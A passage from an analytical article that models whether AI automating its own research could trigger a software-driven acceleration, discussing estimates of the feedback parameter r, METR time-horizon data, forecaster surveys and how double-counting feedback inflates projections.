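| Reported gain in productivity | Strength of the loop | What a tenfold gain in compute eventually becomes |
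|---|---|---|
| 1.4× | 0.14 | 14× |
| 2× | 0.28 | 25× |
| 4× | 0.56 | about 190× |

The strength is probably overstated in every row, because people judge their own productivity poorly and labour is only one input to research. The average also doesn't show any recent change. If the whole 4-fold gain had come in the last 8 of the 16 points, it would be 19% per point, above the threshold. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, call the calibration very loose and a first draft. They don't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

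AI may also speed up only part of the work. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for better algorithms, cut the training time of a language model by 1%, according to Whitfill and Wu. Recent models generally do better on optimisation problems than people given 8 to 40 hours, but they do badly on complex debugging. Suppose training needs two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's compute to zero, total efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt.

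Tadepalli's newer calibration is closer to the threshold. In his model, an explosion requires AI to take over more tasks quickly, or the human ones become a bottleneck. AI must also quickly reduce the compute it uses for each task, or a fixed stock of chips gets spread over more and more tasks. Each condition has its own version of r, and both values must exceed 1.

Tadepalli measures how quickly AI takes over tasks using METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. This horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to better algorithms. From the lengths of METR's tasks, he estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work still left to people. This gives a return of 3.45 for capability, compared with 1.07 for efficiency. The 60% estimate is doubtful because it assumes that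 96 test tasks have the same mix of lengths as the work in a lab.

Tadepalli then drew 200,000 sets of inputs from their uncertainty ranges. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of them, and efficiency had the lower return in 80%. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. The model leaves out experimental compute, which could make an explosion less likely, and research judgement better than any human's, which could make it more likely. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together.

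Forecasters in a METR study from August 2025 were more cautious. The median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster, someone with a strong record of predictions, gave 8%. They answered before most of the evidence from 2026 existed.

### Counting the same feedback twice

The observed growth rates already include some feedback. Labs have long used their growing compute to run experiments, and the 2.8-fold yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency includes the gains from those experiments. The growth in S includes money that investors added because earlier models did well.

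Suppose that research input has always been proportional to A × C. On a steady path, log A then grows r/(1−r) times as fast as log C. With compute growing 4.1-fold a year and efficiency 2.8-fold, that ratio is 0.73 and r is 0.42. Feedback raises the gain in compute to the power 1/(1−r), or 1.73, and 4.1^1.73 is 11.5. This equals 4.1 × 2.8, because the 2.8 already includes all the feedback. A forecaster who applies the exponent again to the 11.5 counts the feedback twice and gets 68-fold a year, or 1.83 OOM instead of 1.06.

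Feedback adds to the trend only when an input departs from it. If compute grew 10-fold in one year instead of 4.1-fold, the extra factor would be 2.4. In this example, feedback would eventually raise that factor to 4.7, which a forecaster could apply on top of the ordinary trend without double counting.

Estimates of r have the same problem. Tadepalli measures research input by staff numbers, which grew about 2.4-fold a year. But the world's stock of AI computing capacity grew about 3.3-fold a year, and some of it went into experiments. If staff make up a third of research costs (a rough figure based on the cost of developing a model) and research compute grew as fast as the world's stock, total research input grew about 3-fold a year. That would lower his r from 1.07 to 0.85, below the threshold.

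Counting scale-dependent methods also inflates estimates of r, because an explosion driven by software alone would have to happen with compute held fixed. Tadepalli pools four estimates of efficiency growth, three of which give an r between 1.07 and 1.36. The fourth, from Gundlach and colleagues, includes only gains that don't depend on scale and gives an r of about 0.10. At that value, a tenfold gain in compute would produce only a 13-fold gain in effective compute. The estimate covers only pre-training and is based on small models, so 0.10 is probably too low, but it comes closest to holding compute fixed.

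AI's own contribution to research will make the next estimates of r harder to get right. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. An analyst who counts only human staff will credit those systems' work to people and overestimate r. Using that r in a model where AI also does research will count the systems' work twice.
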